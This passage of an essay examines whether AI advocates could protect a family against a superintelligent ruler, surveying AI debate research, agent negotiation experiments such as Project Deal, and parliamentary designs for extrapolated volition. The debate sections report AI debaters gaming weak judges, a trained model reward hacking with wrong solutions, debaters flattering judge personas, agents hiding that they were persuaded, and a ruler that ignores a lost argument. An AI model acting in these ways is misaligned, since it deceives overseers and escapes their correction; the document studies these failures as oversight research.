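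*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler procedure with stronger guarantees. The opponent either wins by showing that the first debater's case is too sensitive to single mistakes, or picks one claim to dispute. Suppose the ruler's forecast is sound if most of 99 studies support it, and the ruler says 66 do. If the forecast is unsound, at most 49 studies support it, so the ruler has misreported at least 17 of the 66. An advocate that picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false report, and after ten picks the chance is about 95%. But if the ruler says only 50 studies support the forecast, one false report could reverse the majority, and the advocate would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it uses people's judgements without any information about how people reach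 them.

The ruler's 1,024-step chain would therefore lose under either of the newer procedures, even if every step were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, which is sensible when training an AI. In the valley, the same caution could leave several towns short of water. The ruler would do better to rebuild its case, if it can, on many independent studies, which the advocate could then test by sampling.

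### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first encouraging experiments with AI debaters, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about a text while weaker AI models and people judged. The judges saw none of the text except short quotations, which the system verified. Debate made them more accurate, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive.

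*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, and with a weak judge working alone, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind overview, concludes that debate does not significantly beat asking the judge directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters. An advocate may therefore help a panel most by showing it something new, such as a map of the graves. Helping people reason about documents they already have seems harder.

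In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a judge reaches the correct verdict as the debaters' lead in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Better judges reached the right verdict more often, while better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. But at a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of a correct verdict was only 51.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This estimate extends a trend from current models, and the trend was mostly flat on one of the four sets of questions. Even so, the gap between a superintelligence and a human panel would presumably be much larger than 400 points.

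The results of 2026 are more encouraging about human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements from five experiments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the people began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the people and for two of the AI judges.

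| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved when they heard both sides but not when they heard only one, which is a good argument for giving the resident an advocate. But they were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, and there was no clear improvement on a related question about the same topic. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but most of the AI judges did not improve as people did.

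Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One AI solved a coding or logic problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judging score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single criticism helped about as much as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an advocate should give the panel claims it can test, and that the panel needs the time and means to do so.

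Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AIs work through their disagreements step by step and present what they agree on. With one pair of AIs, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. However, a panel that relies on an agreed statement is more vulnerable if the two AIs have agreed on something false.

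Carro, Elasky and their colleagues used the same model on both sides, so we can't tell from their results how a weaker advocate would do against a stronger ruler.

### Winning by style

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge as the reward. Without an opponent, the AI learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and fell much less afterward. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3%.

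In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanation. On a panel, strict limits would likewise stop the ruler from overwhelming the resident's case with long arguments, but they might leave the advocate too little room to explain why an unmarked grave matters.

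People can be swayed by style too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, technical language, logical fallacies or an early fact that it kept returning to. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, so an evenly divided panel would split roughly 59 to 41. The study kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, though a superintelligent ruler could probably find more effective tricks.

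A panel may reach the right verdict and still form a biased view of other matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater often has several honest ways to win and can use the choice among them to convey something else. Each choice may convey very little, but the total can grow with every round. The ruler could win an honest debate about water supply with examples that also make the valley's families look backward, and the panel might remember this when it hears their next case.

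### When the dispute is about what matters

Suppose debate works and the ruler corrects its survey. It now accepts that the graves are there but still wants to flood them because it thinks the towns' water matters more. Halving would narrow this dispute to a single step too, but nobody could go and check whether the water matters more than the graves. The judges would have to decide by their own values, and a panel from the towns might well disagree with one from the valley.

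Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty. They thought someone could reasonably trust debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether people would let an argument change a mistaken moral feeling. Debate also follows one line of argument at a time, while a decision about the valley has to weigh many considerations together.

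Debate can work on controversial claims, at least when they have correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging disputed factual claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges given human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested AI debaters on subjective questions with no known correct answer. The debaters tended to defend whichever position suited the judge's persona, even when they had earlier favoured the other. An advocate with this habit might play down the graves if the judges liked new infrastructure. The resident would need an advocate that argues the resident's position whether or not the judges like it.

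An advocate can still use debate to show where the ruler has made a value judgement. The ruler might have entered the graves as a $2 million loss at step 911 of its calculation, as if somebody had measured it. The advocate could take the panel to that step and ask who chose the figure. It could also show that the ruler had once moved a road to spare a similar cemetery, which the panel can check. The ruler would then have to explain the difference or change one of the decisions. But it could become consistent by caring less about both cemeteries, and no debate would prove that choice wrong.

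### When the ruler is the judge

If the ruler decides the case itself, the judge is no longer the weakest party, and debate loses its original purpose of helping a limited judge. The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues found suggest what debate would then require, although their judges were weaker than the debaters. First, the advocate would have to be better than the ruler at spotting the ruler's mistakes, which might be possible on a subject that the family had told it about in confidence. Second, the ruler would have to be willing to check what the advocate said.

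Debate discourages lying only because a debater that gets caught can lose. Irving and colleagues worried that a sufficiently capable AI might hack the system so that both sides won every time. A ruler that judges its own case could lose the argument and carry out its plan anyway, without hacking anything.

The argument could still be useful to the families if they could follow it. After ten rounds of halving, they would learn that the ruler's case depends on there being no graves below the waterline, and they could go and look. They would then know the ruler was wrong before deciding whether to refuse to leave.

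## Project Deal: what happens when one side has the weaker agent

Debates between copies of one model don't show what happens when an advocate is weaker than its opponent. Bargaining researchers have tested unequal agents, mostly in simulated sales, though in one experiment the agents traded real people's belongings.

### One market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company set up in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend and talked to Anthropic's model Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Claude agents then advertised the items on the office messaging system, haggled and made deals. Once trading began, nobody could intervene or approve deals.

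Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 real deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods. The evidence about unequal agents comes from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out.

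The table compares how people did with Opus and with Haiku. The p-value is how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
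| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Anthropic compared prices for the same item across different markets, so differences in quality don't affect the results. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The median price was $12, so two or three dollars was a sizeable part of a typical deal. Anthropic cautions that Opus agents may also have found better trading opportunities, in which case these figures overstate their skill at haggling.

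Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the advantage was only about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than others. If this holds more widely, the resident of the valley could not make up for a weak advocate by telling it to bargain harder.

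The setting was gentle. The traders were volunteers who all worked for the company that made both models, and most of the goods were cheap. A seller who got no acceptable offer kept the bicycle, but a family that rejects the ruler's offer may lose the valley anyway.

### Why a weak advocate can go unnoticed

People with the weaker model did not seem to realise that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked their overall purchases and sales from each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

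The 11 were not necessarily mistaken, since someone might reasonably prefer a book they wanted at a poor price to a bargain they didn't care about. But they had better evidence than most clients get, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets, without saying which model had produced them.

An ordinary principal sees only their own agent's results. In the real market, each person took part in between five and six deals on average. An agent that did $2.50 worse on each would have cost its principal about $13, spread over items of very different value. Anthropic needed 782 transactions, many of them for the same items, to measure the difference. The resident has only one negotiation, over one valley. If the advocate returns with an offer of a new burial ground and a memorial, the resident can't tell whether a better advocate would have saved the graves from flooding.

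The resident could ask the advocate how the negotiation went, but the advocate may not report that the ruler persuaded it. Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, describe 4,400 simulations of social networks in which one or two AI agents tried to persuade the others. Agents admitted to changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages, although separate probes showed that their choices had shifted. These agents didn't represent anyone, but an advocate that had come to share the ruler's view of the valley might likewise describe a poor settlement as a good one, and a resident who read every message might find no point at which it gave way.

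A fairer test would run the same dispute several times with different advocates. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to swap books for them, and the company then reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The market's main weakness was that the agents knew too little about their principals. After a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted which of two books their principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A disappointing result can therefore come from a short interview as well as from a weak model.

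An independent body could publish comparisons like these so people could choose an advocate by its record. To test advocates for disputes with a superintelligent ruler, it would need a stand-in for the ruler. An advocate that does well against a weaker stand-in might not do best against the ruler.

### Does the stronger model always get more?

Older experiments broadly agree with Project Deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property in simulated negotiations. More capable models generally got better prices in both roles, but the seller's model mattered more. With the weakest model, GPT-3.5, as the seller, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with up to 14.9 points for the choice of seller when GPT-3.5 was buying. According to Stanford HAI's *The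 Art of the Automated Negotiation*, having the weaker agent typically costs buyers about 2% of the price.

Some mistakes were much more expensive, such as when an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone although its buyer wanted to spend $500. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with larger budgets conceded sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest price. An advocate that knows the family would accept a smaller lake might likewise offer one too early.

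A larger study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), complicates the link between capability and success. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models did reach contracts that produced more profit for the two sides together. They were also more reliable, as the weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

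But a model's capability did not reliably predict its share of the profit. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model also kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models. A stronger model could still do better than a weaker one from the same company. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% as a buyer and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not have shown the differences between companies.

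The largest influence on the split was patience, which the researchers set in each agent's instructions. It accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining shows why patience matters. Two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with every round of delay. If waiting one round leaves the deal worth a fraction δ₁ of its value to the side that makes the first offer and δ₂ to the other, two perfectly rational bargainers agree at once, and the first side's share is

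(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both fractions are 0.9, the first side gets about 53%. If the other side is less patient and its fraction is 0.8, the first side gets about 71%, only because its opponent now has more to lose by holding out. A family can tell its advocate to act as if the family has all year, but this won't fool a ruler that knows they must move before winter.

Current models also benefit less than one might expect from understanding an opponent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale and told some of them what the other side cared about most. The agents grasped this information quickly, but sellers who had it did worse than sellers who didn't, because they tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. The share of negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to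 22%, according to Venkit and colleagues. The final terms depended much more on the first price named than on what the two sides valued. If the ruler opens by proposing a full-height dam, an advocate with this weakness might spend the whole negotiation discussing small reductions in its height.

A less general program can sometimes bargain better. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), purpose-built statistical agents gained more than either leading language models or the 216 human players. They did so by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. This approach is sensible when another trade will soon come along, but risky when there is only one thing to bargain over, such as a valley.

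Researchers disagree about how much instructions matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in an MIT Sloan article that warm agents tended to do better. Aggressive agents could win good terms when they reached a deal, but they deadlocked more often. Competitors who refine their instructions may simply influence their agents more than office workers who mention in an interview that they like to haggle.

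Bargainers can also earn less when others see them as AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports on three-player games in which some players appeared to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 12 pence less per round than players who appeared human, even when all three joined the agreement. If the resident's advocate had to bargain with people from the downstream towns, it might get a smaller share however well it argued.

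### Kulveit's argument about institutions

In a 2025 essay, Kulveit asks what happens when everyone has a loyal AI representative but companies and states have AI too. Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that people now hold 60% of the power to shape events and that companies and states hold 20% each. If only people got AI, their share would grow. But Kulveit finds it hard to believe that each citizen would get a loyal AI while the US government and the companies that build AI had none. If everybody gets one, those who spend more on computing will have more capable representatives.

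Kulveit thinks AI would considerably widen the advantage rich companies already have from hiring better lawyers than most people can afford. Companies and individuals both now rely on human brains, so on many questions a company is no cleverer than the best person working on it, and an outsider can sometimes outwit that person. With AI, the company can buy more thinking than any individual can.

Companies also make poor use of their employees' intelligence, because information gets lost between departments and busy managers delay decisions. AI could remove much of this inefficiency. A single person has far less of it, so would gain less from its removal. Kulveit would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

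Kulveit thinks equal quality would not be enough either. Even if a company's agents were no better than the resident's, it could have thousands of them, all able to share what they know and follow one plan, while citizens' agents serve people who want different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers with separate goals and nobody in charge. A company can have its agents use each other as tools, but the agents of forty families would have to work as peers.

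Kulveit presents the claim about unequal agents as a bet. Kulveit writes that there is no good theory of how differences in reasoning ability affect the bargains agents reach, and that a lack of money forced Kulveit's research group to cut back its experiments on the question. Later studies fit the prediction only in part. Weaker agents often lost money for their principals, but a model's maker and its instructions could matter more than its strength. None of the studies followed people long enough to find out whether small losses add up to a loss of political influence.

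Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, and that personal representatives cannot replace one.

### Equal agents, joint action and small gains

One reply is that the state could provide equal agents to everyone. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) identifies three ways people can be unequal: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they have. The giant parliament, with one equally powerful AI for each citizen, would remove all three differences between citizens, but not the gap between a citizen and whoever runs the scheme. Equal advice is also worth more to people with more resources. An adviser who earns a 10% return makes $100 for someone with $1,000 and $100,000 for someone with $1 million.

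Another remedy is to certify agents so that people's agents deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions this alongside a guaranteed basic service, but says the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve. A shop might accept such a rule to attract customers, but a powerful institution that people cannot avoid has less reason to.

Citizens' agents might also coordinate better than Kulveit fears. They could exchange more messages overnight than forty families could in a year of meetings, and agreement is easier because all forty want the graves to stay dry. The agents could combine their maps, find the lowest dam that spares every grave, and agree that no family will settle alone. But the ruler could then offer a large payment to the first ten families to sign. An agent loyal only to its own family would have to consider the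 offer, while one bound by the joint agreement might have to refuse money its family wants. The families would need to decide in advance which kind of agent to have.

Kulveit accepts the most modest reply, that representatives help at the margin. *PieArena* (2026) concludes that leading models now negotiate about as well as MBA students, based on 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school and over 25,000 negotiations between AI agents. Many people have never negotiated anything larger than the price of a car, so even an advocate far less capable than the ruler could do better for them than they would do alone.

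Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the comparison. Suppose a resident would win 30% of disputes with human officials, 2% of disputes with a superintelligent ruler, and 5% with an advocate's help. The advocate more than doubles the resident's chances against the ruler, but the resident is still much worse off than when officials made the decisions. For representatives to solve most of the problem, as Greenblatt hopes, they would have to do more than improve the resident's chances against the ruler.

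### Equality with the most capable system in existence

If the ruler is the most capable system, no opponent of similar ability exists to use in certification. Somebody would have to build an advocate as capable as the ruler or run a copy of the ruler on the family's behalf. Either way, the ruler would no longer be the only system at its level, and people would have to trust a second superintelligence.

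The advocate would need as much computing power as the ruler uses on this dispute, including the power used by any copies of the ruler working on the case, but not as much as the ruler uses to run the whole society. Because the ruler could increase its effort at any time, the family's allowance of computing power would have to rise automatically, under the control of someone the ruler could not overrule. The advocate would also need the same rainfall records, surveys and cost estimates as the ruler.

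It might be easier to limit the ruler. It could be required to negotiate through an agent no stronger than the family's, with a fixed amount of computing, and to honour whatever that agent signs. This would make the negotiation fairer, but the ruler could still write its agent's instructions and choose the opening offer, which mattered so much in the car sales. The ruler would also have to agree to these limits.

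The family can get some protection even with the weaker agent. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on weaker agents that blocks any contract that would lose money. The family could use a similar simple program to reject any settlement that puts the graves below the waterline, whatever the advocate has come to believe. This check would have to run outside the advocate, since a limit in its instructions did not stop the agent that bought the iPhone. The program could not win the family a better offer, and it would save the graves only if the ruler needed the family's agreement to flood the valley.

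## Delegates who bargain inside the ruler's own decision procedure

The families' advocate is at a disadvantage partly because it is outside the ruler and less capable than it. Some designs instead make a representative of each person part of the superintelligence's decision procedure. The ruler's intelligence would work out what each representative should demand and accept, so nobody would be represented by a weaker agent, as some people were in Project Deal. Nobody has built such a system, and the proposals are thought experiments, some of which include mathematics.

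### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's wishes under those conditions agree.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. The AI would also make much bolder inferences. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

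The further an inference goes, the less the AI should rely on it. Yudkowsky measures how far an inference goes partly by "distance", or how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he would find a volition at long distance incomprehensible.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might defeat a weak, confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so that it would be cautious about approving changes and attentive to anyone who objected. This would help objectors. But later in the same paper Yudkowsky made these rules optional, because requiring broad agreement for every change could also make it too hard to correct the designers' mistakes.

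Where people's wishes conflict, the AI should mostly leave things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of pizza toppings, which people can go on choosing for themselves. The valley is a harder case, because if the AI leaves it alone, the family keeps its graves but the towns go without water.

### A parliament of delegates

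A method for settling such conflicts came from work on how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in maximising total happiness would live mostly for themselves, but might give part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

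In an ordinary parliament, a bloc with 51% of the votes never needs to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

Newberry and Ord (2021) worked the idea out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 forbid pork. The curry would probably lose a plain vote. But Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to bargain their way to the curry, because those who object to pork or clams object strongly and the others have only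 mild preferences.

The parliament can also contradict itself. If it votes on each choice separately, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. One vote covering every decision at once would prevent this, but no person could work through it, though a superintelligence perhaps could.

In the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, each delegate represents a person instead of a theory, and negotiates over what the superintelligence will do based on what that person would want on reflection. According to Arbital, this could let a small minority protect animals, because the minority cares a great deal about them and most people would gain little from harming them. The family in the valley could likewise give up its say on almost everything else to save its graves. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also favour a parliamentary approach to aligning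 AI and suggest ways to test it.

### Today's objection and the idealised self

Despite their name, these delegates are closer to trustees. Each speaks for who a person would become with more knowledge and thought, and never has to consult the actual person.

Suppose the ruler predicts that the resident, after a century of reflection, would no longer mind where the bones lie. The resident's delegate would then vote for the reservoir while the resident was in the valley protesting against it. An advocate would keep objecting, because it acts for the resident as they are today. Conversely, if the resident accepted a payment they would later regret, the advocate would sign the contract and the delegate would oppose it.

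Yudkowsky recognised that this is dangerous when humans do it to each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it". Nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people are bad at such inferences and too fond of interfering for others' good. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, because one that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him.

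That argument is good when the wish is fatal and the prediction is right, but it gives the resident little protection if the prediction is wrong. The resident can tell an advocate that it has misunderstood the graves, but cannot easily contradict a forecast about someone they have not yet become. Yudkowsky does give a person's present decision some weight in their volition, and expects the system to look for outcomes that people would later regret. But the ruler would still decide how much weight to give the resident's present protest. An outside advocate would still be useful because it could at least challenge the forecast.

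### What each side gets without a deal

The result of a bargain depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a side with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger position because it can more easily walk away.

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed how two perfectly rational people with equal bargaining skill would settle. Nash required that no other agreement be better for both, that neither side do better when their positions are identical, and that removing options they would not have chosen make no difference. Only one rule satisfies all three conditions. If the ruler gets x and the citizens get y, and their fallbacks are r and c, they choose the agreement that makes

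(x − r) × (y − c)

as large as possible.

Suppose there are 100 units to divide. Without an agreement the ruler gets 90 and the citizens get nothing, so a deal creates only 10 extra units. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when each gains 5, which gives the ruler 95 and the citizens 5. If the citizens can cut the ruler's fallback to 50, perhaps because engineers would refuse to build the dam, a deal creates 50 extra units and the citizens get 25.

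| Situation | Ruler's fallback | Citizens' fallback | Ruler gets | Citizens get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler can mostly act alone | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| Citizens can obstruct the ruler | 50 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Citizens can block the project | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Citizens can obstruct, and the ruler can retaliate | 50 | −40 | 95 | 5 |

A better advocate cannot make up for a bad fallback. In the first situation, a brilliant advocate that won every extra unit for the citizens would get them only 10, because the ruler would refuse to take less than 90. In the second, a poor advocate that won a quarter of the extra units would get them 12.5.

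The ruler can cancel the citizens' leverage with a threat of its own. In the last row of the table, it answers the engineers' strike by threatening to cut off the valley's electricity, which pushes the citizens' fallback below zero and returns them to 5 units. The two sides might also carry out their threats and both lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side better off, for instance by making conflict less destructive. Such changes might spare the valley a ruinous fight, but they need not shift bargaining power, so the families might not get a better offer.

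Bargaining inside the ruler has a large advantage here because the designers can choose the fallback, whereas the families in a real negotiation have only the leverage they already hold. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the fallback, including the worst available outcome for each party, a lottery that gives one party everything it wants, and doing nothing. Designers could therefore give strong positions to people who own nothing and cannot threaten anybody, but they could also give them to the wrong people.

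### Why a lottery rewards cruelty

Bostrom's imaginary lottery is one possible fallback. Thomas Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the lottery gives extra power to anyone who wants to hurt others.

Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Every delegate represents its person perfectly. The fanatics' delegates would vote for the worst punishment, which would have a small chance of winning in a lottery. The other delegates are desperate to remove that chance, and can do so only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to it. That could be a lesser punishment that everyone votes for.

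Arbital carries a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky accepts the objection and gives some figures. Call an empty future 0, a wonderful one +1 and hell −100, and suppose that 1% of people want hell for everyone else. If all the others agree on the wonderful future, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. They would do slightly better by letting the 1% use all the world's resources in return for doing no harm, which is worth 0. If hell is ten times worse, at −1,000, the lottery is worth about −9. Ordinary people's delegates would then vote for a punishment worth −8 to avoid it.

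The fanatics don't have to bluff, because they really want the punishment. The lottery doesn't have to take place either, because believing in it is enough to make the delegates strike a deal to avoid it. In the valley, a few people who hated the family and wanted the bones scattered could push the family's delegate into accepting the flood as the lesser harm.

Some of the fanatics would surely stop being fanatics if they knew more and thought longer, just as Fred would give up his plan to kill Steve. But Fred's hatred conflicts with his own moral beliefs, whereas the fanatics' moral beliefs require the punishment, and nobody knows how many such beliefs would survive reflection. Arbital itself includes plans for a case in which 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would accept a world where they could own artificial people as slaves.

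Bargaining between delegates was safer in Bostrom's original use, where the delegates represented one person's moral theories. Cederborg (2025) observes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that such delegates rarely want to hurt each other, but in a population of billions some people certainly want to hurt others.

Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations should not start from the lottery, and that people who could overlook this flaw are not reliably clever enough to build such a system.

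### Replacing the lottery

The simplest repair is to tell the delegates the truth, which is that the option with the most votes wins. The fanatics then lose their power, but any united majority can do as it likes. Cederborg describes a 51% majority that would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. In ordinary politics the risk of civil war would hold such a majority back, but a superintelligence carrying out its wishes would remove that risk. The downstream towns could flood the valley without offering the families anything.

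Another approach adds up scores for how strongly each person prefers each option, instead of having delegates bargain. Since people might exaggerate or use different scales, the AI first rescales the scores so that each person's vary by the same amount. This favours people with extreme tastes. Cederborg's example is Bob, who gives full marks to one option and none to any other. With N options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite roughly √N units above the rest. With a million options, the gap is 1,000 units, enough to outvote several hundred people who each prefer another option by two or three units. A superintelligence choosing how to arrange the world would have far more than a million options, so Bob could outvote everybody.

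### A special say over what concerns you

Cederborg's own fix limits which preferences count. Under one version of the rule, the AI ignores any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees that it should count. The AI therefore ignores the fanatics' wish to punish heretics before the bargaining starts, and the heretics' delegates don't have to make concessions to prevent the punishment.

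Cederborg illustrates a drawback of the rule with the case of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everybody else wants Dave to stop liking it, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but one that gives him real influence over preferences about him would leave him alone. No design can do both in this case, so Cederborg argues that people should stop trying to build an AI that carries out the will of a group.

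The rule works well against malice, but in the valley its effect depends on how the word "about" is read. The towns want water, and their preference does not mention the family, so on a narrow reading the rule counts it in full and gives the graves no special protection. The narrow reading also leaves room for cruelty, since somebody who hates the family could ask for an old burial ground to be destroyed without mentioning them. Cederborg himself warns that an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could target whatever Steve cares about.

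A wide reading would count any preference about things that matter deeply to the family, which would protect the graves. But the towns' plan for the valley would then need the family's approval. Somebody cares deeply about almost every place, so a great many other plans would need someone's approval too, and widening the reading further would bring the rule closer to giving everyone a veto.

The exception for well-being causes a different problem. Neighbours might sincerely think the family would be happier if it stopped visiting the dead, and their wish to move the graves would then count as concern for the family. The rule would have to let the family reject such kindness too. Cederborg presents the rule as a large set of possible designs, and thinks a safe system must give each person influence over preferences about them, but that this alone is not enough to make it safe.

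### What a veto for everyone would block

A full veto would let the AI do only what leaves nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that in a population of billions this rules out everything, including doing nothing, because any course of action makes things worse for someone.

Whether that is right depends on what "worse" is measured against. If the baseline is the world without the AI's action, doing nothing always passes the test, so the veto keeps things as they are rather than leaving the AI with no permitted choice. That is still a serious fault. If 1,000 people each have a veto over a plan and each is independently 99% likely to accept it, the chance that all accept is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For a plan that affects billions of people, the chance is practically zero.

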